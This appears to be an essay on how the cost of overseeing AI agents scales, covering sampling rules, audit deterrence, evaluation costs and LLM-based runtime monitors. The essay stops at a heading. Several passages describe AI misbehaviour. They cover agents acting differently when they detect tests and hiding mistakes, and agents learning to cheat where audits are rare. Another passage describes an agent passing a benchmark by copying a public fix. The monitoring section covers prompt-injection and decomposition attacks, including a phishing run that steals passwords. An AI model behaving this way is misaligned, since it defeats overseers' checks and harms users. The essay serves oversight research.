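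This result describes small changes around one equilibrium and has no bearing on the trend. In Pinter's model, the cost of verification depends only on its intensity, so a firm can double its AI capacity and keep the same intensity at no extra verification cost. This assumption makes the share fall as the firm grows. The magnitudes are also guesses, because Pinter got the main parameters by asking four AI models for plausible values. Their central answers imply that agents divert between 1% and 7% of capacity. As a next step, Pinter suggests estimating how much capacity agents actually divert and how they respond to firms' reward rules.

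## How much checking a growing volume needs

In Pinter's model, verification costs the same at any volume, but a bank that checks every credit limit its agents set pays twice as much for checking when the volume doubles. Both patterns occur in practice, and some simple statistics explain when to expect each.

Suppose the bank wants to show that its agents wrongly approve fewer than one application in 10,000. Reviewers draw finished applications at random and go through them again. Let *p* now stand for the failure rate instead of production spending per output. If the agents fail at rate *p*, the chance that *n* random checks all come back clean is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The bank wants that chance to be 5% or less, which gives

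$$(1-p)^n \le 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

because ln 0.05 is very nearly −3 and ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small. For one in 10,000, the exact number is 29,956 and the 3/*p* rule gives 30,000. The 95% confidence means that agents with a failure rate of one in 10,000 or worse would pass this test at most one time in twenty.

The number of checks needed doesn't depend on the number of applications. Thirty thousand checks are 3% of a million outputs and 0.003% of a billion. In the earlier formula for oversight cost, the number of checked outputs, *Nc*, becomes 3/*p*, so the cost of checking them is fixed and becomes a smaller share of total production spending as that spending grows.

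The rule gives the smallest sample that can work, because it assumes reviewers find no failures. That is likely only if the agents are much better than the limit. If their true failure rate is one in 20,000, half the limit, a sample of 30,000 has only a 22% chance of containing no failures. At one in 100,000, the chance is 74%. One failure in the sample raises the number of checks needed to about 47,000, and two raise it to about 63,000. If reviewers notice only 65% of failures, the bank needs 46,000 checks with no failures found.

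### Sample sizes in factories

Manufacturers have worked this way since the Second World War. NIST's *Choosing a Sampling Plan* traces the standard tables to US Army Ordnance in the early 1940s. They became Military Standard 105 in 1950, and the International Organization for Standardization adopted them with minor changes in 1974 as ISO 2859. An inspector looks up the size of the lot, draws the number of items that the table gives, and accepts the lot if the sample contains no more than a set number of defective ones. QCADVISOR's *Sample Size Table (ISO 2859-1)* (2023) gives these figures for the ordinary level of inspection:

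| Items in the lot | Sample | Fraction of the lot |
|---|---|---|
| 501 to 1,200 | 80 | 7% to 16% |
| 3,201 to 10,000 | 200 | 2% to 6% |
| 35,001 to 150,000 | 500 | 0.3% to 1.4% |
| over 500,000 | 1,250 | 0.25% or less |

The sample does grow here, though far more slowly than the lot. A lot about 400 times as large gets a sample 16 times as large. The 3/*p* rule doesn't require this growth. The usual reason for taking a larger sample is that it distinguishes good lots from bad ones more reliably, and a wrong decision about a large lot costs more.

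In other tables, the sample stops growing once lots reach a certain size. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Sampling plans for normal condition of container inspection, Tables I and I-A* (2013), which covers the condition of food containers, sets a normal sample of 84 for lots of up to 6,000 and 500 for any lot over 36,000. In *PPP-C-2020A*, a US packaging specification, the column with the largest samples lists 1,250 in every row from 1,201 items up.

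All these samples are far smaller than 30,000 because factories usually set looser limits. A sample of 1,250 with no failures rules out only failure rates above 0.24%. The last revision of the military standard, the Department of Defense's *Sampling Procedures and Tables for Inspection by Attributes* (1989), covers acceptable defect rates of 0.01% and up, and warns against using the tables where producers can achieve defect rates in parts per million. The bank's limit of one in 10,000, or 0.01%, is the strictest the tables cover.

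### When the limit is a number of failures

Suppose that society tolerates 100 failures a year, however much work AI systems do. At a million outputs a year that is a failure rate of one in 10,000, which takes 30,000 clean checks. At a billion outputs it is one in 10 million, which takes 30 million. Both are 3% of the volume. In general, a limit of *D* failures among *N* outputs means *p* = *D*/*N*, and the 3/*p* rule gives

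$$c = \frac{n}{N} = \frac{3}{D}$$

so coverage depends only on the number of failures that society tolerates.

When the bank opens 100,000 accounts, a limit of 50 fraudulent accounts and a limit of one in 2,000 both require 6,000 checks that find no fraud. When it opens 400,000, the limit of one in 2,000 still requires 6,000 such checks, now 1.5% of the accounts, but the limit of 50 requires 24,000, which is 6% as before.

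The rule needs a correction when there are few failures. A random sample misses each failure with probability 1 − *c*, so it misses all *D* of them with probability of about (1 − *c*)^*D*. Setting this probability to 5% gives the last column.

| Failures a year to rule out | Coverage by the 3/*p* rule | Coverage for one year's actual outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| 100 | 3% | 3% |
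| 10 | 30% | 26% |
| 3 | 100% | 63% |
| 1 | more than everything | 95% |

The last column is lower because each output that reviewers clear leaves one fewer that could contain a failure. Its figures apply to claims about the past year, whereas a claim about next year concerns the agents' underlying failure rate, so the 3/*p* rule applies. To show that it should expect fewer than three failures a year, the bank needs as many clean checks as it has outputs in a year.

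Sampling can't show that a system meets a limit of less than one failure a year. If society tolerates one disaster per century from some use of AI, showing that the system meets that limit would take 300 years of clean results with every output checked, by the rule of three. Any assurance then has to come from something else, such as tests that deliberately provoke the failure or a design that makes it impossible.

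People set limits on both the rate and the number of failures. A limit on the rate is natural where each use brings its own benefit and risk, as with misread invoices. A limit on the number makes more sense where the harm falls on people who gain nothing from the extra volume. Residents near an airport, for example, care how many planes crash, even if crashes increase only because there are more flights. Under a limit on the number, coverage has to stay constant, so the required share can rise as in Baumol's fixed-proportions case.

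### Measuring failures and stopping them

A bank can get a good estimate of how many of its outgoing payments are wrong by checking a random 3% of them. But even if reviewers hold each sampled payment until they clear it, the check stops only about 3% of the wrong ones. To stop every harmful act, the bank has to check every act that could be harmful before it takes effect, or at least while someone can still reverse it.

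Military purchasers made the same distinction. The Department of Defense's *Sampling Procedures and Tables for Inspection by Attributes* (1963) defines a critical defect as one likely to endanger people who use or depend on the product, or to keep a ship, aircraft or missile from doing its job. The purchaser may require the supplier to inspect every unit for critical defects, instead of the sample used for ordinary ones.

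Azevedo (2026), in *Minimal Oversight*, works out the coverage for cases between these two, where checks have to raise the quality of the output to a target. Let *s* be the fraction of outputs that the agent gets right on its own, *t* the target, and *d* the fraction of errors that a check catches and corrects. Checks at coverage *c* raise quality to *s* + (1 − *s*)*dc*, so

$$c \ge \frac{t-s}{(1-s)\,d}$$

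In Azevedo's example, the agent is right 55% of the time, the target accuracy is 80%, and a check catches 65% of errors. Reviewers then have to check at least 85% of outputs, whether the agent produces a thousand or a billion.

An agent that is right 75% of the time needs only 31% of its work checked to reach the same target, and one that is right 80% of the time needs no checks. But users tend to expect more of better systems. If an agent is right 95% of the time and the target is 99%, the formula gives 123%, so even checking everything wouldn't be enough. The bank would need a better agent or a check that catches more errors.

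The formula also requires the bank to know *s*, and corrections can obscure its value. Azevedo reconstructs a software project in which the code reviewer stage is right 62% of the time before correction and 90% after it. A manager who sees only the second figure would think the stage far more reliable than it is, and might remove the checks that raised its accuracy to 90%. Recording each output before anyone corrects it avoids this problem.

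### What breaks a simple sample

The 3/*p* rule depends on checks being independent draws from a system that stays the same. The military standard's tables are similarly meant for a continuing series of lots from stable production, and each lot should, as far as practicable, contain a single type of item made under essentially the same conditions at about the same time. AI systems often don't meet these conditions.

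Failures may cluster. Suppose forgers discover a document layout that the bank's agents always accept, and submit 500 applications with it over one weekend. Random draws from the entire year would still give a sound estimate of that year's failure rate, but a sample from the previous months would show no sign of the forgeries, and all 500 accounts would be open before Monday's review. Clustering also makes checks less informative if reviewers take cases in batches. If they check 300 batches of 100 applications each, and the correlation between outcomes in a batch is 0.1, the 30,000 checks carry about as much information as 2,750 independent ones. Finding no failures would then support an upper limit on the failure rate of only about one in 900.

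The system also changes. A clean sample from one model version is weak evidence about the next, so a careful bank restarts its count with each version. With 12 versions a year it needs 360,000 checks, which is 36% of a million outputs but only 0.036% of a billion. The number of checks also multiplies if the bank wants to meet the limit separately for each kind of task. The fraction to check therefore still falls if growth comes from more of the same work, but it may hardly fall if growth comes mostly from new kinds of work.

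Performance can drift between versions too, as clients and fraudsters change their habits. To estimate how long a system can run before someone has to intervene, Azevedo divides its margin above the quality target by its rate of decline. The reconstructed software project has a margin of 0.064 and loses 0.012 per period, so it can run for about five periods. In simulations, the formula overestimated running times by about 20%. The formula doesn't include volume either, so rechecking on this schedule costs the same at any scale if each recheck uses a sample of fixed size.

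Checking is harder if the system behaves differently when someone is watching. Suppose an agent fails once in 1,000 applications in ordinary use but never when it detects signs of a test. A million clean tests with such signs would not help the bank estimate the failure rate in ordinary use. The bank does better to sample finished work from real applications, because the agent can't behave differently on the cases that will be reviewed if it can't identify them in advance. This helps only if reviewers can recognise failures afterwards, and they will catch a smaller fraction if the agent conceals its mistakes.

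### Putting the checks where the risk is

A single failure rate also gives a wrong payment the same weight as a clumsy meeting summary. Suppose, with invented figures, that a bank's agents make 10,000 payments and write 90,000 summaries. One payment in 100 is wrong, at an average loss of $5,000, and one summary in 20 is wrong, at an average loss of $10. The expected loss is $500,000 from payments and $45,000 from summaries. Checking a random 10% of all outputs would cover, on average, a tenth of the combined expected loss. The same number of checks, used only on payments, would cover every payment and 92% of the expected loss.

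The general rule is to start with the checks that have the highest value per dollar, where value is the chance of failure multiplied by the harm it would cause and the chance that the check would catch it. This can save a lot when a small part of the work carries most of the risk. It will save less if agents keep gaining tools that act directly, such as those that make payments.

Azevedo's main rule takes a different approach, based on how often the agent succeeds at each kind of task. It chooses an amount α of work for the AI system to do under review, for each kind of task, so that the total cost of governing that work is as low as possible while enough of it comes out right. The cost is α² divided by √(*s*(1 − *s*)). The square makes each extra unit of work more expensive than the one before, and the divisor comes from Fisher information, a measure of how sharply data distinguish two nearby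 success rates. The solution is

$$\alpha \propto s\sqrt{s(1-s)}$$

up to a cap for each kind of task. It is largest at a success rate of 75%. At 95% it is about two thirds of that maximum, and at 99% less than a third.

It is hard to say how a manager should apply this rule. Azevedo defines α as the amount of work the agent does under review, and explains the decline at high success rates by noting that review rarely finds errors there. That is a good reason to review a reliable agent less, but not to give it less work. As a rule for review, it would also work badly for the bank because it doesn't account for harm. Each summary would get about twice as much attention as each payment, since the agents get summaries wrong more often. Azevedo weights tasks by value only in an extension, to stop designers from delegating only easy work.

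The evidence for the rule is thin. Azevedo's controlled experiments are simulations built on the same assumptions as the theory, with 80 to 144 task types. Sending work to the right reviewer and prioritizing the most uncertain items raised the success rate from 54.5% to 57.9%. Azevedo did not compare this with strong alternatives such as active learning, in which software picks the most informative cases, and acknowledges that the simulated agents never adapt to the reviewer. If the agent is equally good at every task type, the rule has no advantage over treating all types alike.

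The advice on where to place checks seems more useful. In a chain of agents, an error near the start spreads to everything that depends on it. When Azevedo removed the corrections at the code reviewer stage in a simulated software project, quality fell in all three branches that followed. One check at that stage can replace several later ones, so each finished output needs fewer checks.

### Rare audits with heavy penalties

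Checks can deter failures as well as find them, and deterrence may require far fewer checks. The economist Gary Becker argued in 1968 that people commit a crime when they gain more from it than they expect to lose, where the expected loss is the penalty times the chance of getting caught. Catching people is expensive and raising a fine costs little, so a state can save money by combining rare checks with high fines.

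Suppose a company saves $100,000 a year by skipping its checks. If auditors visit 2% of companies each year and always catch this, any penalty above $5 million makes skipping cost more on average than it saves. The number of audits grows with the number of companies, so it stays the same if a company produces a thousand times as much. Each visit may take longer, but the auditor can work from a sample.

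This argument is strongest for firms with a lot to lose. A company with $1 million in assets can't pay a $5 million fine, so auditors would have to visit 10% of such companies a year to have the same effect. Auditors also miss violations, which lowers the chance of getting caught, and a regulator may hesitate to bankrupt a large employer.

Robert Townsend's 1979 model of costly state verification shows another way to reduce the number of checks. An investor finances a project but can't see what it earns without paying for an inspection. In the simplest version, the best contract sets a fixed repayment, and the investor inspects only when the borrower claims to be unable to pay. A borrower who can pay gains nothing by lying, because the investor would inspect and find the money. The investor therefore pays for inspections only when projects go badly.

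In this model, a borrower cheats by reporting bad news, which is uncommon, so inspecting those reports costs little. The model fits AI oversight poorly because an AI company would cheat by reporting that everything went well, which most companies will report most of the time. An auditor who followed Townsend's logic would have to inspect nearly every report. Random audits of good reports avoid this, but again depend on Becker's high penalties.

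It is unclear whether deterrence works on a model as it does on its developer. A model owns nothing a court could take. The developer can retrain or withdraw it, but the threat deters the model only if it foresees this and its training has given it goals that either action would frustrate. Many instances also run without memory of what happened to the others.

Training can imitate deterrence up to a point. If a developer rewards an agent for finished tasks and penalises it whenever a random audit catches it cheating, the average reward for cheating falls below zero once the penalty times the chance of an audit exceeds the gain. This is Becker's condition, but the agent doesn't have to calculate it. However, an agent that cheats 5,000 times in training, with one audit in 10,000, will probably never receive the penalty, and training will have reinforced the cheating every time. The agent may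 also learn to cheat only where audits are unlikely. Rare audits therefore seem less effective in training than they are for companies, which can read about another company's fine.

Sampling still constrains a model that misbehaves repeatedly, whatever its motives. All copies share the same weights, so one confirmed case is a reason to withdraw them all. If the developer reviews a random 3% of the model's work and reviewers recognise any misbehaviour they see, the chance of catching at least one of 100 attempts is 95%, compared with 3% for a single attempt.

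## Testing models before release

A developer that withdraws a faulty model has to test its replacement almost from scratch. The cost of evaluating one version, *e* in the formula for oversight cost, starts with building the tasks. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* names payments to mathematicians as the main cost of a set of unsolved problems in which a program checks each proposed answer, since both the problems and the checking programs take a lot of labour.

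Testers may also pay people to attempt the tasks, to compare human results with the model's. Good Ventures' *Epoch AI — FrontierMath Benchmark Improvements* (2025) records a $70,000 grant to improve an earlier mathematics test, including a tournament in which mathematicians would try some of the problems.

The model then works through the tasks, often several times. Digital Applied's *Building an AI Agent Evaluation Pipeline* (2026) describes an agent that succeeds in 70% of its attempts, which gives it a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in three tries but only a 34% chance of succeeding in all three. A single pass over the tasks can't distinguish this agent from one that always solves the same 70% of them, and three passes cost three times as much.

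Finally, people or software read the transcripts, because a model can pass a test without doing the work. *The Evaluation Context Protocol (ECP)* (Wattamwar, Anandani and Kakirwar, 2026) describes how an agent can pass a bug-fixing test by copying the original fix from the project's public history.

### Cost per version and yearly spending

With *V* versions a year, and *p* again standing for production spending per output, testing costs the following fraction of deployment spending:

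$$\frac{\text{cost per version} \times \text{versions per year}}{\text{yearly deployment spending}} = \frac{eV}{Np}$$

Suppose each year the cost per version doubles, the number of versions rises by 50%, and deployment spending grows fivefold. The starting figures are invented.

| | First year | Second year | Third year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per version | $5 million | $10 million | $20 million |
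| Versions tested | 4 | 6 | 9 |
| Testing bill | $20 million | $60 million | $180 million |
| Deployment spending | $400 million | $2 billion | $10 billion |
| Testing / deployment | 5% | 3% | 1.8% |

The testing bill triples every year but shrinks relative to deployment spending, which grows fivefold. If deployment spending only doubled each year, testing would cost 7.5% of deployment spending in the second year and 11% in the third. Fivefold growth is fast but plausible for a leading developer. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 alone was 3.7 times its revenue for all of 2025.

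The price of computing matters less to this ratio than one might expect. Say the tests of one version consist of *J* attempts, and an attempt uses θ times as much computing as an average output. Counting only computing, *e* is then *J*θ*p*, and the ratio becomes

$$\frac{V J \theta}{N}$$

The token price cancels out because the developer pays it for both test runs and customers' work. If a developer tests 10 versions with 100,000 attempts each, each attempt is 20 times as long as an average output, and customers receive a billion outputs a year, testing uses 2% as much computing as deployment. This ratio rises if test tasks get longer faster than customers' tasks do. Wages don't cancel, so the cost disease can still affect the part of *e* that comes from paying people.

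For companies that build agents on someone else's model, *V* can be much larger than the number of model releases. Digital Applied recommends running a fixed set of tests every time a programmer proposes a change to the agent. If each run costs $163 and the team proposes 1,000 changes a year, testing costs $163,000 a year. That is 16% of deployment spending if the company spends $1 million a year on its agents, and 0.16% if it spends $100 million.

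Wattamwar and colleagues wrote in August 2026 that evaluation suites can easily take 10% to 15% of an organisation's production budget for language models, but the source they cite doesn't support this. In the cited post, Digital Applied, an agency that sells AI consulting, recommends 10% to 15% as a ceiling on the cost of using an AI model to grade an agent's work. It advises companies to cut back if that cost gets near 25%. Much of this grading takes place on live traffic, after release. The post includes no measurements of what companies spend to support the range.

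### What one run costs

The cost of running the model is better documented. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) is a public project that runs AI agents on standard tests and publishes the cost of each run. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) gives a median of $163 per run for SWE-bench Verified, in which agents fix reported faults in real software. The cost per task ranged from 8 cents with DeepSeek R1 to $32 with Claude Opus 4.1 at a high reasoning setting.

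HAL uses only 50 of that benchmark's 500 tasks, so $163 is not the price of the full test. *EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports costs from June 2026 for all 500 tasks with three leading models. The table also includes the paper's figures for a version of the test with images, and a mathematics test that Epoch AI released in September 2026.

| Test | Tasks | Cost of one run | Cost per task | Reported by |
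|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, HAL's subset | 50 | $163 (median) | $3.26 | Ndzomga |
| SWE-bench Verified, complete | 500 | $715 to $935 | $1.43 to $1.87 | Shi and colleagues |
| SWE-bench Multimodal | 517 | $641 to $2,270 | $1.24 to $4.39 | Shi and colleagues |
| FrontierMath Erdős | 68 | about $20,000 | about $300 | Epoch AI |

The SWE-bench rows come from different models and scaffolds (the software that gives a model its tools and runs it step by step), so the lower price per task in June 2026 does not establish a trend.

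HAL's medians are also more reliable than its extremes. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (Srinivasan and Menzies, 2026) recalculated HAL's costs from the token logs, using one price list for all runs. The published and recalculated figures typically agreed, but in about one run in twenty the published cost was at least five times the recalculated one, and in the worst case 11.7 times. HAL had used older, higher prices for some runs, and the logs for two others appear to have counted cached text twice.

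These costs cover only the fees for using the models. A person who spends ten minutes on each of the 500 transcripts from the full SWE-bench Verified needs about 83 hours. At $50 an hour, that costs about $4,200, roughly five times the fee for running the model. A tester who reads only a sample saves most of this money but may miss the copied fixes.

Even with that reading included, standard benchmarks can't be a large expense for a leading developer. Ten thousand full runs at $935 would cost $9.35 million, about 0.05% of what Anthropic spent in the third quarter of 2026. An academic group pays the same price per run but has no sales to cover it. Gundlach and colleagues argue that high costs have made much of this testing unaffordable for academics and helped create private firms that do it instead.

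### Cheaper ability, dearer tests

Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of testing held steady or rose, even though the price of a given score is falling.

They collected archived token prices from April 2024 to November 2025 and multiplied them by the number of tokens each model had used in Epoch AI's benchmark runs. This gave the cost of running a model through GPQA-Diamond (a test of knowledge and reasoning), a set of mock papers for the AIME mathematics contest, or SWE-bench Verified. They then fitted

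$$\log(\text{cost}) = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \operatorname{logit}(\text{score}) + \beta_2 t$$

where *t* is time, so that β₂ measures how fast the cost changes at a constant score. Their main estimates leave out any model that an earlier one beat on both score and cost. Among the rest, the cost fell 5.3-fold a year on GPQA-Diamond and 11.7-fold on the AIME papers. The estimate for SWE-bench Verified was 4.7-fold, but it rests on 13 data points, and its 90% interval includes no fall at all.

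For the models with the best score at each date, however, running the benchmarks became 3 to 18 times as expensive each year. This range is rough because the paper's samples include only five to seven such models per benchmark. Across all models, the cost of a GPQA-Diamond run rose. The average cost of a SWE-bench Verified run stayed roughly constant, although running it on some models cost thousands of dollars.

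Both trends can hold at once. In an example from the paper, computing gets 10 times cheaper, but the next small improvement in the score takes 100 times as much computing, so the best available result costs 10 times as much as before. New models are often larger, and they write long chains of reasoning before they answer. OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task when it ran its o3 model at the high reasoning setting on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. Costs also rise when agents work in many steps and reread their own transcripts, and when testers ask for several attempts.

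A developer has to test the model it is about to release, which is often its best, so *e* is more likely to follow the rising costs of the record holders. The falling price helps people who want to retest an old level of ability, for instance to check whether a cheap model can now do something that worried them in last year's best model.

### Why longer tasks cost more

Models also become too capable for their tests, and the replacement tests tend to be longer. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures ability by task length, which it defines as the time skilled people need to complete a task. It fits a curve to a model's success rate at different task lengths, and the length at which the curve crosses 50% is the model's *time horizon*. A model with a two-hour horizon would complete about half of the tasks that take skilled people two hours.

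Measuring a horizon well requires tasks both shorter and longer than the horizon. If a model completes most of even the longest tasks, its success rate never falls to 50% within the suite, and the testers have to extrapolate the horizon. They then need longer tasks and people to do them. Suppose they want 30 new tasks of 16 hours each, with three successful human attempts per task, and pay $100 an hour. That costs $144,000, or twice as much if half of the attempts fail and the testers pay for those too. Tasks of 160 hours, about a month of full-time work, would cost ten times as much. Each attempt would also take a month, and the developer may release another model in that time.

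Testers can reuse human results on later models, which spreads this cost across versions. If the month-long tasks cost $1.44 million and last for 20 versions, they add $72,000 to the cost of each, or $288,000 if the tasks become too easy after five versions. Faster progress therefore raises *e* even when wages and the number of tasks stay the same.

Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a test of 68 problems posed by Paul Erdős and chosen by the mathematician Thomas Bloom. All were still unsolved in August 2026, so the test needs no human results for comparison. A model gets one attempt at each problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours, and must write its proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

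GPT-6 Astra solved two of the Erdős problems, for $218 and $247, while four other models solved none. Failed attempts continued until the budget ran out, so the run cost about $20,000 for a score of 3%. Lean makes the answers very cheap to mark, but the model has to do more of the work. An earlier AI proof of another Erdős problem took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical writing and 1.2 million lines in Lean.

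The score also depends on how much the tester will spend. In less systematic attempts, with larger budgets and varied set-ups, GPT-6 Astra solved five of the 68 problems at least once. All its attempts together cost more than $220,000. It solved one of the extra problems in two of four attempts, at $405 and $1,384, both above the official limit. If the ability being tested were dangerous and some users would pay $1,400 for it, a test capped at $300 would offer little reassurance. The required share then depends on the budgets of the most determined users, and wider deployment probably means more such users.

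This test is also becoming less useful as its problems are solved. Epoch AI reports that people or AI systems have since solved 17 of the 68. As of 29 October 2026, no model it had tested had a published training cutoff late enough to include the solutions. Future models may have learned the solutions, in which case Epoch plans to leave those problems out of the comparison.

Long tasks are especially expensive when the aim is to rule out rare failures. By the 3/*p* rule, showing that a model fails less than once in 10,000 tasks takes about 30,000 runs without a failure. For each version of the model, that costs about $98,000 at HAL's median of $3.26 per task, or $9 million at $300 per task.

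### Cheaper tests and what they miss

One way to save money is to drop the tasks that distinguish least between agents. If nearly every agent passes or fails a task, testing one more agent on it adds little information. Ndzomga keeps only tasks that between 30% and 70% of earlier agents solved, which removes 44% to 70% of the tasks. For agents on an unfamiliar scaffold, the best selection methods still put 90% of pairs in the right order.

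The smaller test predicted scores less accurately than rankings. For those agents, it predicted at most 65% of the variation in full scores, compared with 90% in the easiest comparison. A buyer choosing between agents can still use the smaller test because they only need the ranking, but a developer that requires extra safeguards for models scoring above some threshold needs accurate scores.

The selection also removes the hardest tasks, where a new ability would be easiest to notice. In Srinivasan and Menzies's data, the hardest SWE-bench tasks cost $4.38 per attempt, compared with $2.59 for tasks of medium difficulty. Keeping only the 27 medium tasks out of 48 would cut the cost of testing by about 56%, but a company that used them to forecast its costs in ordinary use would underestimate those costs by about 20%.

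Another way to reduce the cost of testing is to stop a run once its result seems clear. Shi and colleagues trained two small classifiers on past runs, one to predict success and one to predict failure. After every step, both estimate the outcome from signs such as repeated actions, error messages and test results. When either classifier's confidence is high enough, the run ends and its prediction becomes the score.

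On SWE-bench Verified, the classifiers stopped 35% of runs early, and 95% of their predictions for those runs were right. This saved 26% of the steps and about 30% of the tokens, while the average agent's score changed by 1.1 percentage points. A lower confidence threshold saved 63% of the steps but changed scores by 4.1 points. On a test of command-line work, with scaffolds that the classifiers had not seen in training, the saving fell to 18%, with an error of two points.

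The method needs a stock of completed runs, so it can't help with a new test, and Shi and colleagues don't recommend it for final scores. It may also underrate strong agents, which is a problem for safety testing. In all four of the paper's ranking comparisons, the three strongest agents scored lower than they had earned, by up to 4.6 points. This is plausibly because the classifiers learned to spot hopeless runs from weaker agents, and stronger agents sometimes recover from runs that look hopeless. Stopping a run early also leaves no record of what the agent would have done next, which matters if the test is meant to catch misbehaviour as well as measure skill.

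Srinivasan and Menzies report the largest saving, for a buyer choosing one of many agents. The target was to pick, 80% of the time, an affordable agent that the data could not distinguish from the best affordable one. Successive halving divides the first round's budget equally among all the agents, removes the worse half, and gives each remaining agent more tasks in the next round. Running all 34 agents on 48 SWE-bench tasks would cost $5,400. Successive halving reached the target for $354, or 6.6% of that sum.

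That target is lenient, since one agent that counted as indistinguishable from the leader scored 14.6 points lower, at a fifth of the cost. With a quarter of the full budget, the method found the exact best agent only 60.5% of the time. The 6.6% figure also depends on the tester knowing what each task will cost before running it. Without that knowledge, successive halving was the cheapest method on four of seven benchmarks, rather than cheapest or tied on all seven. Successive halving saves money by abandoning weak candidates, so it does little to help a developer decide whether a single finished model is safe to release.

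Many tests are already too small to lose tasks without harm. Suppose two agents attempt the same *n* tasks and disagree on *m* of them, with the same agent winning every time. If they were equally good, the chance of a result that lopsided in either direction would be

$$2\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^m$$

This falls below 5% only when *m* is at least 6, so the smallest gap the test can establish is 6/*n*, which is 12.5 percentage points with 48 tasks and 25 points with 24. In practice each agent wins some of the disagreements, and Srinivasan and Menzies estimate that with 48 tasks the true gap has to be about 21 points for the test to detect it 80% of the time.

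## Monitoring deployed systems with other models

A runtime monitor has to read the deployed system's work, so its cost grows with the system's output, unlike that of a test suite. Whether oversight also takes up a growing share of the total cost depends on how much the monitor reads and writes for each step the agent takes.

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) defines a monitor by what it reads, when it checks and how it scores. It may read only the agent's latest message or the entire transcript so far, and it may check after every message or only after the agent's own. At each check it writes a short rationale and a suspicion score from 1 to 10. A score at or above a set threshold raises a flag. In the paper's design a flag ends the run, while other systems pass the case to a more expensive model or to a person. The operator chooses the threshold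 by deciding what fraction of harmless work they are willing to interrupt.

The timing of a check affects its cost and usefulness. In one of the benchmark's transcripts, an agent carries out a phishing attack over 72 messages. It commits at message 25 to sending the fraudulent email, collects the passwords that come back, and mails them to the attacker at message 68. A monitor can report the theft after reading the finished transcript once, but it has to check during the run to prevent the theft.

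### What it costs to watch one task

Pramod and colleagues count the tokens that the monitor reads and the tokens that it writes, each at its own price:

$$\text{cost} = \kappa_{\text{in}} \sum_t r_t + \kappa_{\text{out}}\, n \sum_t w_t$$

Here *r*_t is the number of tokens the monitor reads at check *t*, *w*_t is the number it writes, and the two κ are the prices per token. Scores vary between attempts, so the monitor may write *n* separate verdicts at each check and average them.

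Suppose an agent takes 200 steps, and each step adds 500 tokens to the transcript. A monitor that reads each step once reads 100,000 tokens. One that rereads the whole history at every step reads 500 × (1 + 2 + … + 200), or about 10 million.

The agent rereads its history in the same way, so rereading alone doesn't raise the monitor's share as tasks get longer.

The discount for cached text lowers both bills. The operator pays full price for 100,000 of the agent's tokens and a tenth of that price for the other 9.95 million, which adds up to the price of about 1.1 million fresh tokens. A rereading monitor gets the same discount if it has its own cache, each check begins with exactly the same text as the last one, and each check runs before the cache expires. A monitor that puts the newest message at the top of its prompt loses the discount, and its reading costs about nine times as much as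 the agent's.

The table uses invented prices of $1 per million tokens for fresh text, 10 cents for cached text and $5 for text the agent writes. The agent writes 200 of the 500 tokens in each step. At these prices, 200 steps cost $1.30.

| What the monitor does | Cost for 200 steps | Relative to the agent's cost, 200 steps | Relative to the agent's cost, 2,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the finished transcript once, writes 1,000 tokens | $0.11 | 8% | 1% |
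| Reads each step once, writes 50 tokens per step | $0.15 | 12% | 1.5% |
| Rereads everything at each step (cached), writes 50 tokens | $1.15 | 88% | 99% |
| The same, but writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning | $2.10 | 162% | 108% |
| The same, with five samples per check | $6.10 | 471% | 147% |
| Rereads everything without a cache, writes 50 tokens | $10.10 | 780% | 972% |

Only the monitors that reread everything and write little take a larger share as tasks get longer, and with a cache that share levels off near the agent's own cost. The others take a smaller share, because the agent's rereading comes to dominate the total. (The figures for 2,000 steps assume that agent and monitor can still take in a transcript of a million tokens. Agents often summarise their older history instead, which limits the rereading for both.)

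A monitor's cost depends heavily on how much it writes, and according to Pramod and colleagues, asking it to reason step by step multiplies that text by 10 to 100. The table also leaves out the monitor's instructions, which the monitor has to process at every check. Even with caching, instructions of 2,000 tokens would add about 4 cents to the cost of each design that checks at every step. That is small next to $6.10 but a quarter of the bill for the monitor that reads each step once.

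Using a smaller model can offset the cost of rereading. Large models cost roughly ten times as much as small ones. With caching, a monitor that rereads everything would cost 11 cents on a model at a tenth of the price, less than using the expensive model to read each step once.

### What the extra reading buys

Pramod and colleagues ran their monitors on about 6,200 transcripts with two kinds of attack. In a decomposition attack, the user splits a harmful request into steps that each look harmless. In a prompt injection, a harmful instruction appears in an email, web page or other text that the agent reads. The operator could tolerate flags on at most 10% of harmless transcripts.

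As a monitor reading only the current message, Gemma 4, a small open model, caught 78% of decomposition attacks and 82% of injections. When it read the full history and judged the agent's current action, it caught 94% of decomposition attacks and nearly 100% of injections. This cut the share of decomposition attacks missed from 22% to 6%, but it costs about eight times as much in the example above.

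Giving a monitor more text doesn't always help. Another monitor also read the full history, but it checked after every message, not only the agent's, and it judged the topic of the messages instead of the agent's actions. It cost more and did no better than chance at detecting injections. Changing the wording of the monitor's task costs nothing, and in this case it made more difference than the amount of text.

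Smaller models detected decomposition attacks well but were worse at detecting injections. The scores below are the chance that a monitor rates a harmful transcript higher than a harmless one, where 50% is guessing. On decomposition attacks, monitors that read the full history scored at least 90%, even with a 2-billion-parameter model. On injections, the better of these monitors fell from 98% with 27 billion parameters to 81% with 2 billion. A company that tests only on decomposition attacks may not notice that a cheaper monitor is worse at detecting injections.

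Catching an attack at the right moment was harder. The full-history monitor placed its first flag between the agent's first harmful commitment and the completion of the attack in only 43% of decomposition cases, mostly because it flagged too early. A design that makes two calls for each agent message, one to quote suspicious passages and one to score them, reached 50%. The transcripts were synthetic, and Gemma 4 wrote nearly all of them. Pramod and colleagues also chose the thresholds on the same data they scored, which inflated the timing figures by about 12 percentage points on average.

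### Anthropic's classifiers and the cascade

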